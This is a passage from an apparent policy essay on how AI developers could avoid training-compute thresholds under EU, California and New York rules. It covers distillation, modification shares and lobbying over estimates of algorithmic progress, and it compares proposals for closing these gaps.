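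Casper and colleagues would normally leave openly available models out of the count, because records of how they were made are unreliable and everyone can use them. To stop a developer from publishing its own base model just to exclude it, they suggest still counting anything the developer released within about six months before the new project began. A developer could wait out the six months, but in the worked example the threshold would fall by about 40% in that time if it moved in monthly steps, leaving less compute available under it for the second half of the training.

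The last way to split a run is to train several models side by side and combine them. If a developer merges their parameters into a single set, Erben and colleagues would add up the computation, counting any shared base model once. A developer can also combine trained models into a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several specialised networks and uses only some of them at each step. Erben and colleagues would then count only the largest model, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 rather than 10^26. Their reason is that the combination draws on abilities the models already have and does not necessarily create new ones. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide computation, though they saw no evidence that the practice would become common. The Commission counts the sum in both cases. This may overstate what a combined model can do, but it is the safer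 choice if the threshold falls. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, a mixture-of-experts model built from eight models of 1.25×10^25 FLOP each would stay exempt after two years of cuts, despite using 10^26 in total.

### Calling new training a modification

Counting training compute is harder when one company trains a model and another continues the work. Most such work is small, and Pistillo and Villalobos put typical fine-tuning at less than 1% of the cost of pre-training. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. A regulator cannot examine them all, so it needs a minimum size below which it can ignore modifications.

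The Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the minimum is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk.

Pistillo and Villalobos would set the minimum at 15%. They derive it from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to its training compute raised to the power of 0.15. Because results vary by about 1% from run to run, they treat a 2% fall in error as the smallest reliable improvement. Achieving that requires

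0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up.

The EU's one-third test leaves a gap for models trained just below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If one company trains a model with 9.9×10^24 FLOP and another adds slightly less than 3.3×10^24, the total is about 1.32×10^25. The first company has stayed below the threshold, and the second has not become a provider under the test. If two more companies in turn each added slightly less than a third of the compute used for the model they received, the total would reach about 2.3×10^25.

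The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an earlier draft of the rules, covered this case. A company modifying an exempt model would have had to add its own compute to the original model's, if it knew or should have known the original figure, and take on the heavier duties if the sum exceeded 10^25. The final rules for modifiers do not include this requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk. However, the Commission would first have to notice the model.

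The draft also compared a modification with a third of the legal threshold, whereas the final test uses a third of the original model's compute. The gap between these limits would grow as the threshold fell. Suppose a developer finished training a 10^26 FLOP model before the first cut, and two years later the law covers new runs above 1.25×10^25 FLOP. Under the draft's approach, another company could use about 4×10^24 FLOP to modify the old model before becoming responsible for it. Under the final approach, it could use 3.3×10^25 FLOP, more than twice the size of the largest exempt new run. A law with scheduled cuts would do better to use whichever limit is lower.

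California and New York set no minimum share. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that post-training could push a model over the threshold even if the original run was below it, and advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. In California, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. If modifiers count as having trained the model, adding 2×10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9.9×10^25 would be enough to make the modifier a frontier developer. This would close the EU's gap, but a modifier can apply the rule only if it knows how much compute the original model used, and developers rarely publish that figure.

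### Distillation and the missing teacher

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student gains much of the teacher's capability with far less computation than the teacher needed. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek produced partly by distilling the more powerful R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1.

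Estimates of the saving vary widely. Pistillo and Villalobos put it at up to tenfold, but much of their evidence is about the student's smaller size rather than the compute it saves. In one experiment they chart, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. At the other extreme, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss reincarnation, a related method that reuses systems trained by reinforcement learning. It cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new system only had to match the old one, and by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better.

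In the worked example, a tenfold reduction in training compute would offset about 27 months of threshold cuts. A student model could match a teacher model trained with 10^26 FLOP while using 10^25 FLOP of its own, and would still be below the threshold after two years.

The EU counts only part of this process. A provider must include the student's own training and the computation used to generate private training data. If the teacher generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The computation used to train the teacher does not count, although Casper and colleagues had recorded the Commission's draft as counting it. The Commission also excludes the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody can reliably distinguish it from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, though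 its rivals could then use the data too. Generating synthetic data can take a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4 model.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when signed in December 2025, because it also covered models distilled from a frontier model. Amendments in March 2026 removed that clause, along with a condition that a frontier model must have cost more than $100 million in compute. Cooley says the new definition follows California's. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

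The removal probably changes little for a company that distils its own frontier model, because training the teacher already makes it a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, it must still publish a safety framework, although it may not have to publish a report on the student. The removal matters more for companies that distil somebody else's model. They may never train anything above 10^26 FLOP themselves, and the amended law no longer covers them on the basis of the teacher model.

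Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student model. The EU's duties generally apply to models on the market, but the Commission includes models used internally for processes essential to a product or service. A teacher used to train a commercial student arguably fits that description. The provider could dispute this, and the Commission would have to know that the teacher existed.

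Several proposals would close the gap, but all have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues would count all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. Erben and colleagues object that nobody can work out how much of a teacher's training ends up as capability in the student, and would count only the compute the teacher uses to produce its outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold or setting a threshold ten times lower for models trained this way. Covering every such student does not depend on a disputed estimate of savings, but would include tiny students that pose no serious risk. A legislature could exclude them by adding a minimum size or a capability test for the student.

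### Distilled copies and reproduction cost

Distillation also causes a problem for a threshold based on the compute needed to reproduce a reference model, because the law has to specify whether a distilled copy counts as a reproduction. Suppose, using invented figures, that the reference model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the best method for training an equally capable model from scratch takes 5×10^25 FLOP, a developer distils a copy with 2×10^24 FLOP, and the multiplier a is 1.

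If the copy qualifies, the threshold drops in one step from 5×10^25 to 2×10^24 FLOP, a factor of 25. Nobody has learned to train such a model from scratch with that little compute, and the copy could not exist without the original. But the law would now cover ordinary runs of 3×10^24 FLOP that produce much weaker models. If copies do not qualify, the threshold stays at 5×10^25 FLOP, and anyone with access to a suitable teacher model can match the reference model using a twenty-fifth of the compute at which the law applies.

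Counting the teacher's training compute solves both problems in this example. The copy's total becomes 1.02×10^26 FLOP, so it is not the reproduction that uses the least compute and does not move the threshold. That total is also well above the threshold, so the copy's developer has to comply. The solution fails if the teacher is an open model that the law leaves out of the count, as Casper and colleagues propose. It is also hard to apply if the teacher belongs to another company that keeps its training compute secret.

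A more workable rule would measure reproduction cost only from models trained from scratch and cover distilled copies separately, as New York's original law did. The boundary between the two would still be unclear, because public web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text, and a model that its developer honestly describes as trained from scratch may have learned something from another model's output. An agency would need rules on what training data a reproduction may use, whichever reference model the legislature chose.

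### Expanding old models and spending more on inference

In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train a model of that size from scratch. The highest figure comes from a small image model, and the same technique saved 39% and 60% on two small language models. Savings for frontier models could be quite different.

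The EU counts the computation used to produce any weights that a developer reuses, so expanding a model does not hide its earlier training there. Expansion still makes training more efficient, as any better algorithm does. Pistillo and Villalobos would reflect this by lowering the threshold for expanded models, from 10^26 to 5×10^25 or even 2×10^25 in the American case. If the threshold is also falling on a schedule, this could count the same gain twice, because the scheduled cuts are already meant to track better methods. If the law applied the full 76% reduction after the first yearly cut, a developer expanding an old model would face a threshold of 8.4×10^24 FLOP while everyone else faced 3.5×10^25. Erben and colleagues are wary of writing a rule for each technique, because new ones can appear in less than a year.

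A developer can also train a smaller model and have it use more compute each time someone runs it. None of these laws counts this inference compute once the model is in use. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. That would offset more than four years of cuts in the worked example.

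Using more inference to avoid a training compute threshold may take a lot of compute. On their figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per token of output. Raising that to 10^14 might give it the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but after about a trillion tokens the extra inference would have used as much compute as the smaller training run saved. A popular chatbot would reach that total quickly. The trade makes more sense for a developer that needs answers to a few difficult questions, for example in its own research.

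Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. But the amount of inference can change with every request, and a customer may choose it, so a developer could no longer calculate before training the total to compare with the threshold.

The table compares the counting rules now in force in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027.

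| Computation | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Counts if it is fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or another material modification |
| Modification by another company | Makes that company a provider if it exceeds a third of the original compute | Counts, with no fixed minimum share |
| Earlier training of merged or expanded models | Counts | Definition does not mention it separately |
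| Training of a distillation teacher | Excluded | Not mentioned; New York removed its clause on distilled models |
| Generating private training data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Inference after release | Not counted | Not counted |

### Chips and mergers just below the line

Nobody has shown that AI developers choose the size of their training runs to stay below a legal threshold. This would be hard to show even with full compute figures, because developers have other reasons to use less compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, argues that companies already want to cut compute costs and that a threshold strengthens this incentive. A distilled model just below the threshold might be an attempt to avoid the law or just a cheaper product. There is clearer evidence of threshold avoidance for other regulated products.

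In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power as the restricted A100 but transferred data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of the H100, the H800. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A year after the first rule, the US government removed the transfer rate from the test, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, scored 2,368 on the government's new measure of processing performance, just under a limit of 2,400.

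This is strong evidence that a company will redesign a product to fit a legal limit, and do so again when the limit changes. For the A800, Nvidia reduced only the feature that the rule measured and kept the computing power that mattered most to many buyers. Distillation could similarly let a developer preserve a model's capabilities while staying under a compute threshold that doesn't count the teacher model's compute. But export controls work like a ban, and Nvidia stood to lose an entire market, so it had far more reason to redesign its product than a developer facing only reporting duties.

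Merger control is a better comparison for reporting duties. Companies in the United States must notify the antitrust agencies before completing mergers above a certain size, and in 2001 that threshold rose to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that size range increased. Larger mergers, which companies still had to report, showed no similar change.

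Wollmann's study shows that once companies no longer had to report certain deals, they made more of the kind that agencies might have opposed. It does not show that they adjusted the size of their deals to stay below the limit. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) examined that question in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* and found about 40% more deals than expected just below the notification thresholds. The contract terms of these deals tended to leave more freedom in valuing the company being bought. The EU's 30% margin gives AI developers similar freedom. However, notification can lead agencies to block a merger, so it exposed these companies to more than paperwork.

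### What a smaller run costs in capability

A common reply is that these tactics matter little, because a developer that uses less computation gets a weaker model. Erben and colleagues rely on this when they describe training compute as resistant to circumvention. It is a good reply to simple resizing, but mainly when the planned run is far above the threshold rather than slightly above it. By the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, cutting a run from 3.8×10^25 to 3.5×10^25 FLOP raises the model's prediction error by about 1%, too little to detect reliably. Cutting it from 10^26 to 3.5×10^25 FLOP raises the error by about 17%.

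Newer training methods weaken the reply. Epoch AI, writing with policy researchers at Google DeepMind, compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. They think o1 was probably GPT-4o with additional training in step-by-step reasoning, which likely took less than 10% of the original pre-training compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50% on difficult mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. They estimate that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from having o1 generate more reasoning before answering, which uses inference compute that does not count towards a threshold.

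The comparison also shows a weakness in minimum sizes for modifications. An addition of less than 10% falls below Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% minimum and far below the EU's one third. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave techniques out of detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of the total, though a regulator could ask for a particular technique to be included. Each of these rules could exclude the most compute-efficient way of making a model much more capable. Counting every phase is better, but it would still add only 10% to the total when the model's ability improves by much more.

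Small amounts of training can produce only limited gains. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. But small models like this still seem less flexible than larger ones across different subjects. Reasoning training also depends on a strong base model, so a developer that has to keep its base model small starts at a disadvantage.

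Developers above the threshold can use the new methods too, so a company that stays below it will usually still trail the leaders. Regulators who only want to examine the most advanced models may lose little if such a company escapes examination. This doesn't help enforce a ban on a particular capability, because the company's model could have that capability even if a larger run would have produced a better model.

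## Lobbying over how algorithmic progress is measured

Developers can split or relabel a run to reduce the computation they have to declare. Under a re-estimated index, they can also try to keep the threshold high by persuading the agency that algorithms have improved less than they have. The agency divides the threshold by g, its estimate of progress since the last review, so a lower g leaves more runs exempt for the next year. Nobody has lobbied over such an index yet, because no law contains one. But researchers' estimates differ so widely that a lobbyist could find a respectable one to support almost any position.

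Barnett's range of threefold to sixtyfold a year gives an idea of the stakes. If the agency accepts the lower figure, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP falls after one year to

10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3×10^25 FLOP

and if it accepts the higher one, to

10^26 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.7×10^24 FLOP.

A run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, about 4×10^24 FLOP, would be exempt by a wide margin in the first case and covered in the second. After two years, the thresholds would be 1.1×10^25 and 2.8×10^22 FLOP. The lower threshold is close to the level at which monitoring starts under Scher and colleagues' treaty.

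Going by incentives alone, a developer planning a run in the affected band wants a low g. A company whose models are already far above the threshold gains little from a low g, and may prefer a high one that puts its smaller rivals under the same duties. Under a ban, a developer with a stored model from before the cuts has a similar reason to want a high g, because a lower threshold makes it harder for competitors to catch up. Governments will often side with their own AI companies, while groups worried about catastrophic misuse will want the threshold to fall quickly.

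### How researchers estimate progress

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by how well each predicted text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their finding that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold and attributes it to a 2024 study.

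Developers with the most computation may also have the best methods, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse in a statistical model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Ho and colleagues' results imply that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this total by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them gives 21.7-fold, but all the changes combined saved only 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the type of network common in language models before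 the transformer replaced it.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to match a transformer at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a better level. Extrapolating to the size of training runs in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The move to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. All other changes together contributed a gain of about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9% a year.

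These experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude, according to a 2026 review in Epoch AI's newsletter. The finding that gains depend on scale is therefore more secure than any figure for the largest runs. It is still a serious problem for an index, because an agency would get a different g depending on the size of run it studied and the older method it used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues note that progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and nonexistent against another.

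The effect of scale on algorithmic progress matters most under a ban that caps run sizes. The usual method attributes to algorithms any improvement that extra computation doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this misspecified because past progress has favoured large runs. In an extreme case it describes, better algorithms stop helping once developers stop adding computation. If reality is anything like that, an agency that caps run sizes and keeps dividing the threshold by the historical rate will lower it faster than methods improve, and developers will have good grounds to ask for a smaller g. The paper also suggests that researchers under a lasting constraint might get better at using small runs, which would call for a larger g.

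The sixtyfold estimate comes from 2025 work by Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty. It measures how fast the training computation that later developers need to match an existing capability falls. For each of several benchmark scores, Scher identified the models that set a new record for the least training computation needed to reach it, and drew a line through them. The weighted average of the slopes is about sixtyfold a year, and the median is sixteenfold. Scher's overall guess was twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

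Some of these lines rest on only a handful of models, as Epoch AI's review points out, and one implies progress of 30,000-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. Ho and other colleagues tried three methods in 2025 and got central estimates of sixfold, tenfold and twentyfold a year. The review settles on tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and describes this as a guess that could change from one day to the next.

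The newest work has not narrowed the range of estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author has no experience training language models, estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by only about 30% a year since 2018. In October, Tadepalli averaged four estimates and got 2.5-fold.

| Estimate | Progress in a year | Threshold after one year, from 10^26 |
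|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09 | 9.2×10^25 |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithm only | 1.3 | 7.7×10^25 |
| Tadepalli, average of four estimates | 2.5 | 4.0×10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 | 3.7×10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 1.7×10^25 |
| Epoch AI's review, best guess | 10 | 1.0×10^25 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 6.3×10^24 |
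| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 1.7×10^24 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The February essay uses the example of nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at a six-hundredth of the training cost. The essay guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better algorithms 5, tuning to particular chips 2.5, and better data 8. Over seven years, algorithms alone would give a g of 1.26 a year, and algorithms and data together 1.69. An index meant to track capability should include data, because a model is equally dangerous whether its efficiency came from better data or better algorithms. A developer could still argue that an index of algorithmic progress should leave data out. Cheaper hardware and chip tuning don't belong in the index because they don't reduce the number of operations in a training run.

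### Which models set the pace

An agency also has to decide whether to count distilled models. Including them raises g, because a student model reaches its score with little computation of its own. A developer that wants a high threshold can fairly object that nobody could have trained the student without the teacher. The effect of excluding them is uncertain, because according to Epoch AI's review, some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

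The index should follow the same counting rule as the threshold, so it should include a teacher model's training only if the law does. Under the EU's guidelines, a student model's computation excludes its teacher's training. An index for that threshold would have to include students and count their computation the same way. Otherwise, developers could use distillation to reach the target capability while staying exempt.

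Whether the index follows the best model or the average one matters more. In a hypothetical example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP at the start of the year. By the end, the most efficient developer needs 10^25 and the typical developer 3.3×10^25. An index that follows the best model gives g = 10, and one that follows the average gives g = 3. With g = 3, the most efficient developer can reach the capability with less than a third of the threshold. With g = 10, the law covers a typical developer's run of 2×10^25 FLOP, even though the resulting model would be weaker than those the legislature had in mind.

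Efficient developers should therefore prefer an index that follows the average. They can reasonably argue that an index that follows the best model depends on a single figure, which may be wrong. A company could understate the computation behind a published model to bring its rivals under the law, whereas shifting an average would take many false figures. The average is probably good enough for reporting duties, but a ban on a capability has to follow the best model because a single developer can break it.

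### Which test defines equal capability

Progress looks very different from one test to another. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training computation. On four of six tests, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, with an error below 2%, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising.

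An agency that used one of those four tests might conclude that g was close to 1 and leave the threshold unchanged. If it used the mathematics test, it would have to cut the threshold. A developer hoping to avoid a cut could point out that a law about biological weapons or cyberattacks has little to do with mathematics problems. A supporter of the cut could reply that a test stops showing progress once most models score near the maximum.

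Developers also train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use. Epoch AI's review treats this as a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates, because models do generalise to some extent. Combining benchmarks into one score makes each test less important. Epoch AI has built such an index and uses it with data on training compute to estimate progress. But companies could still lobby over which tests to include, how much weight to give each and when to replace those that have become too easy.

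### Post-training and inference

Most estimates capture pre-training better than post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute post-training uses. The few figures that exist suggest the omission is large. Epoch AI's review lists work that found a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has informally put post-training progress at threefold a year, without explaining how it got the figure. If that were right and pre-training also improved threefold a year, g would be 9 and the threshold would fall to 1.1×10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3×10^25. A developer could truthfully say that the evidence for the post-training factor is poor, but leaving it out would assume that post-training has not improved, which nobody believes.

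The agency has to decide how much inference compute a model may use during the test. If a recent model can reason without limit, it may match an older one that took far more training, which makes g higher than if both models had the same allowance. Developers would probably argue for equal allowances, since otherwise the comparison credits training methods with gains that users pay for when they run the model. The better allowance for a safety law is whatever a malicious user could afford, which may be a lot for a single dangerous task. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing threshold regimes attach no duty to inference, but an index with a generous allowance would bring inference into the law indirectly, by lowering the training threshold for everybody.

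### Handling the uncertainty

Even if everyone agreed on the data, the agency would have to choose a number from a range. Tadepalli's average comes with a 95% range of about 1.5- to 7.5-fold a year. The middle of the range would put the threshold at 4.0×10^25 FLOP after one year. A rule that recognised only well-proven progress would use the low end and set it at 6.6×10^25. A precautionary rule would use the high end and set it at 1.3×10^25. The relative gap widens if the agency makes the same choice every year. After three years, the threshold would be 2.8×10^25 using the low end and 6.3×10^24 using the middle.

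Industry has a fair case for using low estimates of algorithmic progress when a threshold cut brings new duties, because governments normally have to justify a burden before imposing it. High estimates are easier to defend for a ban on something irreversible. Choosing between them is a policy decision, and a legislature should make it openly in the law. If it leaves the choice to the agency's statisticians, companies will lobby over what looks like a technical detail.

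Weights are another such detail. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate based on the price of running openly available models, and a sixth each to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, a study of image recognition, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that does not depend on scale. These weights suit Tadepalli's purpose, which is to study how much research AI systems could do with a fixed stock of chips, but they do not suit a training threshold. Without the price-based estimate, the average is about 1.95-fold a year, and the threshold after one year is 5.1×10^25 FLOP instead of 4.0×10^25. A lobbyist could get the higher threshold just by correctly pointing out that the agency had used a figure meant for another purpose.

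### Why price is a poor measure

Figures for the falling price of AI are easily mistaken for figures about training computation. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The full analysis, in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

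If an agency used 13 as its g, the threshold would fall to 7.7×10^24 FLOP in a year. But the price of using a model also depends on chip prices and the seller's profit margin. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by some of the same researchers as the study of transformers and LSTMs, found that prices for a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. With the effects of competition and cheaper hardware removed, the fall was about threefold a year. Even that figure describes the computation needed to run a model, not to train one.

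Training computation can rise while the price of a capability falls. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual so that it costs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that increasing training computation by a factor of 10 to 100 saves about a factor of 10 in inference. The extra training computation lowers the price of the capability, and an agency that relied on prices would lower the threshold in response.

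Measuring progress by prices would also give lobbyists more estimates to choose from. Roodman and Bye found price declines of 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. An older analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Companies could also influence a price index directly by giving or withholding discounts.

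### Choosing the reference model, test and margin

Under a reproduction-cost threshold, companies would lobby over the reference model, the test for matching it, and the multiplier a.

Suppose a legislature had named Grok 4 as the reference model when xAI released it. A month later, GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation, so the threshold would have fallen by about 80%. If the legislature had waited and named GPT-5, the threshold would have started at that lower level. The choice between two equally capable models therefore affects the threshold only until someone demonstrates the more efficient one.

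The level of capability has a more lasting effect. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so using a reference model from one year later could make the starting threshold about five times higher. Developers could reasonably argue for the newer model on the grounds that people have lived with the older one for a year without disaster.

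The choice of test determines how easily a model trained with less compute can count as matching the reference model. If it has to match the reference on all twenty tests in a set, a developer can match it on nineteen with much less compute and the threshold will stay the same. If one test is enough, a small model with specialised training could lower the threshold for general-purpose models that are much weaker at that task. A legislature worried about a particular danger should test for that danger and accept that the threshold will sometimes cover harmless models.

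The multiplier is simpler to lobby over because everyone can see its effect. In the worked example, lowering a from 1 to 0.5 halves the threshold, which equals eight months of cuts, and lowering it to 0.1 equals about 27 months. With a low multiplier, the threshold would also cover many runs that could not come close to the reference model. Still, the argument would be more public than one over weights in a statistical appendix, because the multiplier is a single number in a statute.

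### Lobbying over the EU's threshold and dates

Governments have already lobbied over the EU's threshold, though it isn't tied to an index. Bertuzzi (July 2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the regulatory burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules.

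Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The threshold was still the same in late July, a year after the reported push by France and Germany.

Their position had merit whatever its motive, and Erben and colleagues also recommended an increase. A government that wants to help its own companies can ask for the same number as an expert who wants regulators to concentrate on the most dangerous models. If the EU adopted a re-estimated index, these governments would probably turn to lobbying over which models and tests it used, where outsiders would find the same interests harder to recognise.

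Companies and governments can lobby to postpone the dates in a fixed schedule, even though it contains no estimate to argue over. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start. Companies had asked for more time, and the technical standards meant to help them comply were indeed late.

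High-risk duties depend on how people use a system rather than on its training computation, but a legislature could postpone a scheduled threshold cut in the same way. In the worked example, a sixteen-month delay would leave the threshold four times higher than planned. A developer that expects the legislature to postpone the cut has less reason to rush a training run and more reason to spend money on lobbying.

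### Published methods, independent estimates and limits on each cut

An agency could publish its list of models, its choice of tests and its formula before it collects the data. Outsiders could then check the work. After Ho and colleagues published their 2024 estimate, Whitfill found a bug in the code that changed the numbers very little. Publication would not stop lobbying over the method, since a company could run each proposed formula on public data and see which one suited it. But the company would have to defend its choice in public, and could not ask for a different formula each year without attracting notice. The agency should keep the test questions secret, or developers will train on them.

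Using several independent teams to estimate progress would make it harder to influence the result through any one of them. Suppose five teams report progress of 2, 2.5, 3, 6 and 10. The median is 3 and the average is 4.7. If the last team raises its estimate to 60, the median stays at 3 but the average rises to 14.7, so the agency should use the median. The teams would have to answer the same question, because the published estimates measure different things. They would also have to use separate evidence. Tadepalli's average already includes Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, so including both would count that evidence twice. Opponents of a cut would point out that Scher helped write a treaty to limit computation, and supporters would raise a similar objection to any team with industry money. A panel that includes both kinds of team is easier to defend than an attempt to find researchers with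 no opinion on the policy. The panel would still depend on developers for much of its data.

Limits on each change reduce what lobbying can achieve. If the law required every yearly g to lie between 1.5 and 4, the threshold after one year would be between 2.5×10^25 and 6.7×10^25 FLOP. Lobbying could then move it by a factor of at most 2.7, compared with 20 if the agency could choose anything from threefold to sixtyfold. But if progress is faster than the limit allows, the threshold will be too high. If g should be 10 and the law allows only 4, the threshold after two years is 6.25×10^24 FLOP instead of 10^24. That may be tolerable for a reporting duty, but it would defeat the purpose of a ban. Carrying over the part of a cut that the limit blocked to later years would help only if progress slowed down.

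The agency could also measure total progress since the law began, instead of multiplying yearly estimates together. Suppose true progress is threefold a year and companies persuade the agency to accept twofold in the first year. The threshold falls to 5×10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3×10^25. If the agency measures only the second year's progress at the second review, and does so correctly, the threshold becomes 1.7×10^25. If it measures both years together, it finds ninefold progress and sets the threshold at the correct level, 1.1×10^25. Under this method, companies would have to win the argument again at every review to keep the threshold high.

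## Withholding or timing the disclosure of efficiency gains

If the agency relies on public information, a developer can also keep the threshold high without lobbying, by leaving an efficiency gain unpublished.

A developer may not have to hide its method to conceal an efficiency gain. According to Epoch AI's review, researchers estimating progress need to know how much computation trained each model, how capable it is and when it came out. A developer that sells access to a model reveals its capability and release date. If the developer keeps the training computation secret, outsiders have to guess the figure or leave the model out of their estimates.

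### What a secret gain is worth

Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and the best methods become six times as efficient over a year. A twofold gain is public, but one developer has found a further threefold gain and kept it secret. The agency measures g = 2 and lowers the threshold to 5×10^25 FLOP. With full information, it would have used g = 6 and lowered the threshold to 1.7×10^25 FLOP.

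The developer can now train a model with 4×10^25 FLOP and stay exempt. With the methods available at the start of the year, the same model would have needed

6 × 4×10^25 = 2.4×10^26 FLOP

which is more than twice the original threshold.

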